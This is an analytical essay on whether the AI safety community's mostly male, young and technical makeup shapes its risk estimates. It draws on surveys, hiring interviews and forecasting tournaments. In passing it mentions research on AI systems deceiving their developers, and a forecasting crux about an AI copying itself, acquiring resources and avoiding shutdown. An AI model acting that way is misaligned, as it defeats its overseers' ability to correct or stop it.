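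In Britain, women also view AI more negatively than men do. In April 2026 King's College London asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over whether they agreed that AI is positive for humanity. Among women, 44% disagreed and 18% agreed. In the whole sample, 39% disagreed and 24% agreed, which implies that men were fairly evenly divided.

The evidence on whether women are more concerned than men about AI's effect on jobs is mixed. McClain and colleagues found that male and female experts were about equally concerned about job losses, and that men and women in the public differed little on most specific worries. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, who surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, found that women were more likely to emphasise economic risks such as job displacement. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can be very concerned about job losses without considering them AI's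 main economic effect.

There is less evidence on how men and women view extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. But existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, so fear of extinction probably isn't why women are more concerned.

The wording of questions about extinction also matters. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. This kind of question measures how people rank dangers rather than how probable they think each one is. A woman might think AI is more dangerous than a man does but not pick it, because she thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely causes.

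### Why men tend to see less risk

A simple explanation for the gap is that women know less about AI and distrust it because it is unfamiliar. In the 2026 Pew survey, 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women reported being more anxious about AI, knowing less about it and using it less than men did. It suggested that stereotypes and a lack of role models discourage women from learning technical skills.

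Men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024 and only 3 points more likely in 2026, but the gap in attitudes did not narrow. In both years, about 22% of men and half that share of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country or society. Among experts, who know the technology well, views differ by sex at least as much as they do among the public.

Research on other hazards suggests that social position affects how people view risk. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans, who rated the danger of 25 hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women, non-white women and non-white men, a pattern now known as the white male effect. Non-white men's ratings were much closer to women's than to white men's, so biological differences between the sexes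 cannot fully explain the pattern.

About 30% of the white men produced most of the effect by rating the hazards as extremely safe. The other white men answered much like everyone else. The 30% tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the others, and they trusted experts and authorities more. They were also more likely to agree that future generations can take care of themselves when facing the risks of today's technology.

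Men in the AI safety community have a similar education to these men but share few of their attitudes. Hardly any are conservative, and many want to protect future generations above all. Given their sex and race, one would expect them to worry less about a new technology, so something else must explain their fear.

In 2007 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and four colleagues, including Slovic and Mertz, argued that the white male effect arises because people dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens an activity on which their group's standing depends. In their survey of 1,800 Americans, the effect came largely from white men who favoured social hierarchy and individualism. Commerce gives such men status, so they might resist the idea that industry is dangerous.

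If Kahan and his colleagues are right, people who build AI for a living should tend to play down its dangers, and the optimism of male experts fits that prediction. But alignment researchers gain status and salaries from taking the dangers seriously, so by the same theory they have a motive to exaggerate them. The theory therefore can't show which group is closer to the truth.

AI also divides people differently than environmental hazards do. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that men saw less risk than women in medical diagnosis by AI, in driverless cars and in AI generally, but that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in AI diagnosis and driverless cars. If Kahan's account of pesticides applied to AI, conservatives would probably have seen less risk than liberals.

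### Risk aversion and exposure to harm

Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three colleagues tested two other explanations in their North American survey. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), they proposed that women are generally more averse to risk and more exposed to harms such as job losses, bias and widening inequality.

Respondents rated on a scale of one to ten whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. NDTV reports that men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, both below the middle of the scale. The researchers measured risk aversion partly with hypothetical lotteries, which show whether people prefer a certain gain to a gamble.

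The survey also included an experiment that varied the chance that a company's adoption of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Men and women supported the adoption about equally when the gains were certain, but women's support was lower when they were uncertain. This is good evidence that aversion to uncertainty explains part of the gap.

Exposure to harm is harder to assess. Transformer cites a United Nations report that found that jobs done mainly by women were almost twice as likely as jobs done mainly by men to have high potential for automation. But Borwein told Fortune (2026) that women saw AI as riskier than men did, whether it threatened their jobs or complemented them. Women may worry about other people's prospects as much as their own. The Persistent's *Why Women Don't Trust AI* describes an Oxford-led study of about 8,000 people in Britain that linked women's lower use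 of generative AI to concern about its effects on society, such as harm to mental health, privacy and the climate.

Risk aversion doesn't necessarily affect how likely people think a danger is, so a community with more women might support a pause in AI development more strongly without changing its estimate of the risk. In 2023, American men were about one and a half times as likely as American women to oppose a pause.

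### How much equal numbers would change

The survey figures can show roughly how much a shortage of women might distort a group's average opinion. Suppose a group of AI experts has nine men for every woman, the ratio AE Studio gives for alignment researchers, and its members answer as the men and women in the 2024 expert survey did. The share who are more concerned than excited would be:

0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 24% = 12.3%

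With equal numbers of men and women, it would be:

0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 24% = 17.5%

The group would become more worried, by 5.2 points. The same calculation for other questions gives:

| Answer | 90% men | 50% men | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: AI's effect on the US will be negative | 13.1% | 17.5% | +4.4 points |
| Experts: AI's effect on the US will be positive | 60.3% | 49.5% | −10.8 points |
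| Public: AI's effect on society will be negative | 36.7% | 39.5% | +2.8 points |
| Public: AI is advancing too quickly | 59.0% | 63.0% | +4.0 points |

Raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would move the overall average by 40% of the gap between men's and women's average views, so even a large gap has a modest effect. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts would still be far less concerned than the public, 51% of whom were more concerned than excited about AI.

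The shortage of women could make the community overestimate the danger only if its female members were less worried than its male ones. Suppose men in the community put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average and women put it at 10%. The average would be 19% with nine men for every woman and 15% with equal numbers. That change would matter, but the community would still be alarmed about AI.

These results do not apply directly to alignment researchers, who chose their field partly because of their views. If only deeply worried people apply for jobs in AI safety, hiring more women will not make the workforce more or less worried. If women face more obstacles than men, the few who persist may be more committed than their male colleagues. Or the women who stay may be those who are comfortable with the prevailing views.

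The gap can even reverse inside the community, since male effective altruists favour longtermist causes slightly more than others in the movement do.

The expert survey has its own selection problem. McClain and colleagues invited authors and presenters from 21 conferences, and only 12% of the eligible people on their list responded. About 210 respondents were women, enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. But the list included conferences on ethics and fairness as well as technical ones. If the women were more likely than the men to come from the ethics conferences, part of the gap reflects their field, and men in that field might give similar answers.

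### Male and female alignment researchers

The only direct comparison of men and women in the field comes from AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Women were slightly less likely than men to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar subject. They were more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. AE Studio concluded that the field should try to recruit more well-qualified women.

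A ratio of nine men to one woman means only about a dozen women answered. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale. If answers within each sex have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the averages of 12 women and 105 men has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Two groups with identical views could easily appear to differ by half a point, and one or two unusual respondents could produce most of a small gap. AE Studio also compared the sexes in an exploratory search through many questions, which makes chance findings more likely.

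If the difference over engineering is real, it could help explain why the shortage persists. Employers who consider a technical degree essential will hire mostly from subjects with few women, and the people they hire will tend to consider their own training essential. But most respondents wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, so at most the women felt more strongly about a change that many men also favoured.

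### Which risks, or how large

Some critics believe that the lack of women has more effect on which dangers the community studies than on how large it thinks they are. The expert survey gives this some support, since female experts were far more worried than male ones about bias, the misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information from AI, but not about job losses or AI impersonating people. Women were also more likely than men to think that AI designers do a poor job of taking women's experiences and views into account (64% against 31%).

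Medicine provides better evidence that sex can affect the choice of problems. In 2021 Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson reported that, across more than 400,000 American biomedical patents, all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce inventions that concerned women's health. The men may have worked on problems they had met in their own lives, and need not have misjudged how serious women's diseases were.

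Similarly, a team testing an image generator for dangerous uses may be quicker to check whether it will produce fake sexual images if the team includes several women, since women are the main victims of such images. But being a woman gives no obvious insight into whether an AI system will deceive its developers, so there is less reason to expect women to choose differently from men among the technical problems that occupy most alignment researchers.

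Transformer suggests that the influence also runs the other way, and that women are scarce in AI safety partly because the field gives low priority to present social and economic harms. If so, hiring women without changing the agenda would achieve little. A woman who joins a team with a grant to study deception will work on that topic, and she can redirect the team's work only if she has some say over what it does next.

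Evidence about the size of the danger is weaker. The public surveys suggest that a mostly male group will be too optimistic, if the gender gap among safety researchers resembles the public's. But the survey questions concern AI's effects in general, and there seems to be no published comparison of male and female safety researchers' estimates of extinction risk. The LessWrong census collects respondents' sex and their estimates of the chance of global catastrophe, so its organiser could compare men's and women's answers. However, the 2023 sample had only about 60 respondents who were female at birth, and the confusing wording of that year's catastrophe question would make the result unreliable.

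The critics' claim is therefore plausible, mainly because there is some evidence about topics and almost none about estimates.

### What recruitment has changed

The community has tried to attract and keep more women. Magnify Mentoring matches women, non-binary people and transgender people with mentors in effective altruism, and the Athena programme has trained women in alignment research. Effective altruism conferences also hold meetings for women and other underrepresented groups.

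There is little sign that these efforts have changed the overall balance. The share of men in the EA Survey stopped falling after 2018, and LessWrong remains about 90% male. At a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, a reporter for Transformer found mostly men, nearly all of them white.

The programmes may still have helped the women who took part, or prevented the numbers from getting worse. No programme seems to have compared its participants with similar women who did not get a place. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and check two years later how many in each group worked on AI safety.

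Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field seldom do anything without concrete proof that it will work. Nobody has yet made the community much more diverse, so there is no such proof, and this discourages people from trying.

Members also disagree about whether to recruit particular groups. Some effective altruists argue that the work demands sacrifice and offers little job security, so it would be wrong to press it on people who already face disadvantages. Others reply that women can decide for themselves whether to make that sacrifice, and that the way members treat women may be what deters them. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported allegations of sexual harassment from several women in and around the movement. If such treatment drives women away, outreach to students will not fix the shortage.

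Hiring from more disciplines might bring in more women without any programme aimed at them. If women make up 20% of candidates from technical subjects and 50% of candidates from law, psychology and the social sciences, a field that hires equal numbers from each group should end up about 35% female. It would also gain people with different training. Recruiting women only from the computer science departments that already supply the men would improve the sex ratio, but it might add little variety in how researchers think.

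## Youth and short careers

The community recruits many people at or soon after university, so it is inexperienced as well as mostly male and technical. People early in their careers might defer to a few leaders, misjudge forecasts or misunderstand how governments work. They might also see dangers that established researchers dismiss. There is good evidence that the community is inexperienced, but much less evidence that inexperience has changed its view of AI risk.

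### Where inexperience enters

Half of the respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had got involved in effective altruism by the age of 24. The membership is ageing, however, and the share in full-time work rose from 48.6% in 2020 to 56.7% in 2024. On average, respondents had been involved for nearly six years.

Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had been in the field for less than two years. But rapid growth shortens the average career, whatever the age of the recruits. If a field doubles in two years and nobody leaves, half its researchers will have been in it for less than two years.

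Training programmes show more directly who is entering the field. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants. The 63 scholars who took part equalled about an eighth of the field's technical researchers, whom MATS estimated at roughly 500. Almost half of the scholars were still students, and only 10% had finished a PhD. Some had worked in industry, and 21% said they would otherwise have spent the winter at a technology company on work unrelated to alignment.

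The alumni had similar qualifications. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

Applicants may have become more qualified since. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) puts the doctoral share at 20% in the sixth cohort and 28% in the ninth. It gives 8% for the tenth, but that cohort's percentages total only 75%, so the fall may be an error. Degrees are also a rough guide to age, since a 45-year-old engineer and a 22-year-old graduate may both have only a bachelor's.

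### How youth could shape beliefs

Newcomers may adopt the opinions of the people who train and hire them. To test this, a researcher could ask trainees to estimate AI risk before they meet their mentors and again a year later. If their estimates had moved more towards their own mentor's than towards other mentors', that would be good evidence of deference. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

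Mentors and funders may influence which topics new researchers study. MATS chooses mentors, who then pick scholars to suit their projects. In winter 2023–24, 52% of scholars' presentations were about interpretability, and MATS said it wanted the subject to be less dominant. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But scholars may have applied to interpretability mentors because they already liked the subject.

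AE Studio found that researchers' own forecasts of AGI differed from those they attributed to their colleagues. This is evidence against simple deference, because researchers who copied what they took to be the common view would have shown no such difference.

Junior researchers may keep their doubts to themselves. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A junior researcher who needs a mentor's endorsement therefore takes a risk by telling that mentor the project is pointless.

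Young researchers have also seen fewer forecasts fail. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. People who remember the disappointment that followed may distrust new confident predictions. Today's students have mostly seen AI advance faster than they expected, as did 85% of respondents to the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). Either experience could mislead, and people who lived through failed booms may be slow to recognise a real one. Scoring older and younger researchers' forecasts on the same AI questions for several years would show which group forecasts better.

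The evidence about institutions is stronger. MATS's interviewees said that many technically able candidates for policy jobs did not know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People with these gaps may propose rules that no agency could enforce. They may also misjudge the risk of catastrophe, which depends partly on whether governments would step in.

A third possibility is that people who have never had another career find it harder to leave the field, and so harder to change their minds. The MATS figures make this doubtful for young programmers, many of whom could find work at a technology company. A 45-year-old who has given up a good salary and has children to support may depend on the field more than they do. Researchers could learn more by asking people who leave whether their estimates of risk fall once their income no longer depends on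 the field, but the community's surveys mostly miss people who have left.

Youth could also be an advantage. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth usually gains acceptance because its "opponents gradually die out" (quoted in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, 2016). His own career only partly fits the remark. He introduced the quantum at 42, but later thought the young Einstein had gone too far in proposing that light consists of particles.

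Research on scientists' ages gives the idea limited support. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites one study that found no decline in creativity with age, and another in which middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues examined what happened after eminent life scientists died in mid-career. Researchers who had not worked with them began publishing more in their fields, and this work was unusually likely to be highly cited. That suggests a dominant figure can keep rivals out, regardless of age. AI safety also has dominant figures, and young researchers with no attachment to the AI of the 1980s may still be very attached to essays they read as teenagers.

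### Age and public opinion

If youth itself made people fear AI, young adults should have been the most worried all along. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
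| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Until 2025, people under 30 were the age group least concerned about AI, or close to it. A community of young people worried about the dangers of AI formed in those years even though most of their generation was relatively unconcerned.

A single poll cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of being born in a particular period, because everyone aged 25 in a given year was born at about the same time. Repeated polls help. Most of the people who were under 30 in 2026 had also been adults under 30 in 2024, when 39% of the group were concerned. They made up about ten of its twelve birth years. If none of them had changed their minds and every newcomer had been concerned, the share in 2026 would have been:

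10/12 × 39% + 2/12 × 100% ≈ 49%

The actual figure was 55%. The calculation assumes that each birth year has the same number of people and that those who turned 30 were typical, and sampling error could account for a few points. Even so, young adults almost certainly became more worried themselves, rather than being replaced by a more worried generation. Jobs may be part of the reason, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

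The relationship between age and worry also depends on the question. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 American adults how AI would affect the country over the next ten years. Among those under 30, 47% expected the effect to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In McClain and Park's poll, however, the older group was slightly more concerned. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the age difference in the Annenberg poll. People who had not used AI in the past month were the most pessimistic, but those aged 65 and over were the least pessimistic age group despite having the largest share of non-users.

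Young people are more optimistic about AI than older people on some questions. YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026) found that they were more likely to trust AI. In YouGov's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast* (2026), 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for all, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over.

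None of these questions concerned extinction. In the Harvard survey, around 40% of undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree. But the survey had no older group for comparison, and students who already cared about the subject may have chosen the class.

### Career stage among AI researchers

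Seniority may matter more than age. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risk from highly capable AI than more senior researchers did. The analysis also describes more than 100 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, had with academics. The less experienced academics were more sympathetic to his concerns, though they may have been more willing to agree with a fellow student.

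The analysis of the 2022 data was rough and did not control for other differences between junior and senior researchers. It also found that researchers who had been undergraduates in North America gave higher probabilities of a very bad outcome than those from Asia or Europe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next round of the survey, in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 10% for researchers from Asia and 5% for those from North America. The two comparisons used different questions, but the gap between juniors and seniors could likewise disappear or reverse in another survey.

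If the gap is real, several things could cause it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Junior researchers may have met the arguments about risk during their training, when their seniors had not. The date of entry could also matter, because anyone with five years' experience or less in 2022 had known only modern neural networks, whatever their age. To separate these causes, a survey would have to compare people of different ages who entered the field in the same year and know the same amount about safety, then repeat the comparison in later years. Even then, the results would not show whether the junior or senior researchers were right.

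### Eminent believers and eminent sceptics

Defenders of the community often respond to criticism of its youth by naming older scientists who share its concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google at 75 and began warning that AI could escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, came to similar views. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, also warns of the danger. Sceptics can name Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, who dismisses such fears. LeCun, Russell and Bengio were born within four years of one another, so age can hardly explain why they disagree.

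The examples of Hinton and Bengio disprove only the crudest version of the charge, that nobody with long experience could take the danger seriously. Both also changed their minds late in successful careers, so they did not absorb the idea from a student club. But people name them because they are famous and agree with the speaker. Suppose 5% of 2,000 senior researchers feared a catastrophe, compared with 30% of junior ones. Junior researchers would then be six times as likely to fear one, and defenders could still name 100 eminent believers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that individual experts' estimates of extinction risk run from effectively zero to near certainty, so almost any opinion will have a distinguished supporter.

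### Why experienced people struggle to get in

Employers in AI safety say they want more experienced staff. MATS's interviewees reported plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* lists research managers and executives among the hardest people to find, and says a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who had a strong track record, could lead work independently, and cared deeply about AI risk.

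Many experienced people have tried to enter AI safety, with mixed success. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who had entered the field or were trying to, and with seven people on the hiring side. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify continuing to try.

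Part of the difficulty is that employers do not know how to assess an outsider's career, as three organisations admitted to the interviewers. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in fact tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, added that several people had called former officials too rigid for AI work.

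Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Employers also have reasons for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly on real tasks, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

It is hard to test applicants' knowledge of AI safety without also testing whether they agree with the field's priorities. The Lateral Workshop, a programme for experienced professionals, received over 700 applications for its first three-day course. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that most unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed those priorities, and he recommends LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours podcast as places to learn them. He also advises applicants to look into neglected future risks, because companies and governments already devote more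 effort to current ones. Organisers can reasonably expect applicants to know the subject, and Jacob says he disliked answers that seemed to guess at what reviewers wanted. But a lawyer who has worked on discrimination cases for 20 years and thinks those harms are more urgent would probably do badly. Selecting people this way could make the community older without changing which risks it notices.

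Money is another obstacle. The post *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) argues that volunteering, public writing and months of private study favour people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. One of the writer's mentors was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income.

Young applicants are also unlikely to be hired. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* says that so many people now apply for "entry-level" posts that beginners have almost no chance of getting one, and advises them to start doing useful work without waiting for an employer. Five of the 18 experienced professionals had already done something similar by working on their own projects. They no longer have to convince a hiring manager that they fit in, but they still need someone to fund them.

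## Forecasters and AI-risk experts in the same tournament

Superforecasters are mostly male and highly educated, like the AI safety community, but few of them belong to it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the same risks and try to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Ties to effective altruism were much more common among the experts, so the tournament is the closest thing to a test of whether the community's estimates depend on belonging to it.

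### Who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the recruitment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which applicants counted as experts.

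Karger calls the expert group a convenience sample. He acknowledges that some of the experts had ties to effective altruism and that they may have been younger than readers would expect experts to be. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

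Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the danger. If both suspicions are right, the true gap between the groups is wider than the tournament found.

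### Stages and rewards

Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, which earned cash prizes.

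For short-term questions, the organisers set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts. A payment in 2100 would not motivate participants, so for long-term questions they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and were scored on how close those predictions came. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his colleagues found that people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-term questions as people paid for accuracy. Both groups did better than people who received neither payment.

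Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, so it gives no credit for noticing a danger that everyone else has missed. The tournament's headline figures avoid this problem because they are participants' own estimates. But participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100.

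That result is limited evidence that better forecasters worry less, because superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their similarity may account for some of their apparent skill.

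### How far apart they were

The table gives the median estimates at the end of the tournament. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

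The experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 200 times the superforecasters' estimate. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and about eight for 2100, so the groups disagreed less, in relative terms, the further ahead they looked.

The gap also appeared for nuclear war, where nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.55%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Specialists may worry more about their own subject because they know more about it, or because worried people choose to study it. For asteroids and other natural causes, both groups gave about 0.004%. The geological record offers some guide to how often such disasters happen, so both could start from the same figures.

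Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. They may have had a general sense that civilisation is fragile, in which case their AI estimates partly reflect an outlook they would have held without ever reading about AI. Karger's alternative explanation is that someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build has good reason to rate both risks highly.

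All these estimates may depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. The researchers then showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and their median estimate fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have been choosing the lowest number shown, since several did so again after the researchers removed the smallest examples. At the time of his interview, Karger had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities than the public, but even a smaller effect could change their estimates greatly.

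### Why the argument changed so little

During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Some of this convergence may be due to dropout, because about half of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can fall when worried people leave. Karger also thought that growing attention to AI safety in the news might have reassured some experts.

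Several participants thought the format discouraged real discussion. They argued in writing, on a website, with teammates they mostly knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Karger followed the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others childish.

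Sometimes an expert would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. This objection has some merit, since experts who copy Ord's estimates add no independent evidence. But it does not address Ord's reasons, so it gives the expert nothing to reconsider.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People have less reason to resist this habit when they won't live to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-term estimates.

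The extreme long-term forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make forecasts like these. The mistake about other people's views is stronger evidence, since someone whose friends and colleagues mostly fear AI could easily assume that informed people in general fear it too.

### A second attempt with committed opponents

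Critics of the tournament said that its participants had too many subjects to cover and that its experts did not represent the case for concern very well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls.

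The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two other experts, all of whom had given very low estimates in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. This selection suited a debate between strong opponents, but the gap between the groups is not evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters usually are.

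At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. After eight weeks the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to political and public attention to AI since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

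Lack of effort does not easily explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The difference in hours reflects poorly on the concerned participants, although they may have known the subject better at the start.

### Questions that might change minds

FRI asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most would have an answer by 2030. The institute gives the example of a participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise the estimate to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possibilities average out to the original figure:

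0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Even a crux as informative as this will most likely move the participant by only about five points, and away from the sceptics.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. FRI calculated that for a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only 1.2 points on average, or about 5%.

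Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would change its views in response to results in alignment research, or to a long war between major powers, which might set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics would change theirs in response to new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Much-discussed subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, would change neither group's views much.

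FRI asked about each question separately, so several surprising answers together might change people's minds more than these figures suggest. It is also unknown how well people can predict their own reactions.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but it could make a close-knit group slow to correct a mistake, because everyone may wait for someone they respect to change their mind first, even when the evidence would have persuaded each of them alone.

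### Agreement about the longer term

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of the risk by 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances that AI would have at least one of several terrible effects within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. These effects included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

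The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable machine, and that society would respond to the danger. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

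That last difference is relevant to homogeneity because a community that attracts people who enjoy abstract argument will contain few who distrust it on principle. Few members would therefore reject a long chain of reasoning without first finding the faulty step. But the project did not test whether trust in such arguments makes people better or worse at forecasting.

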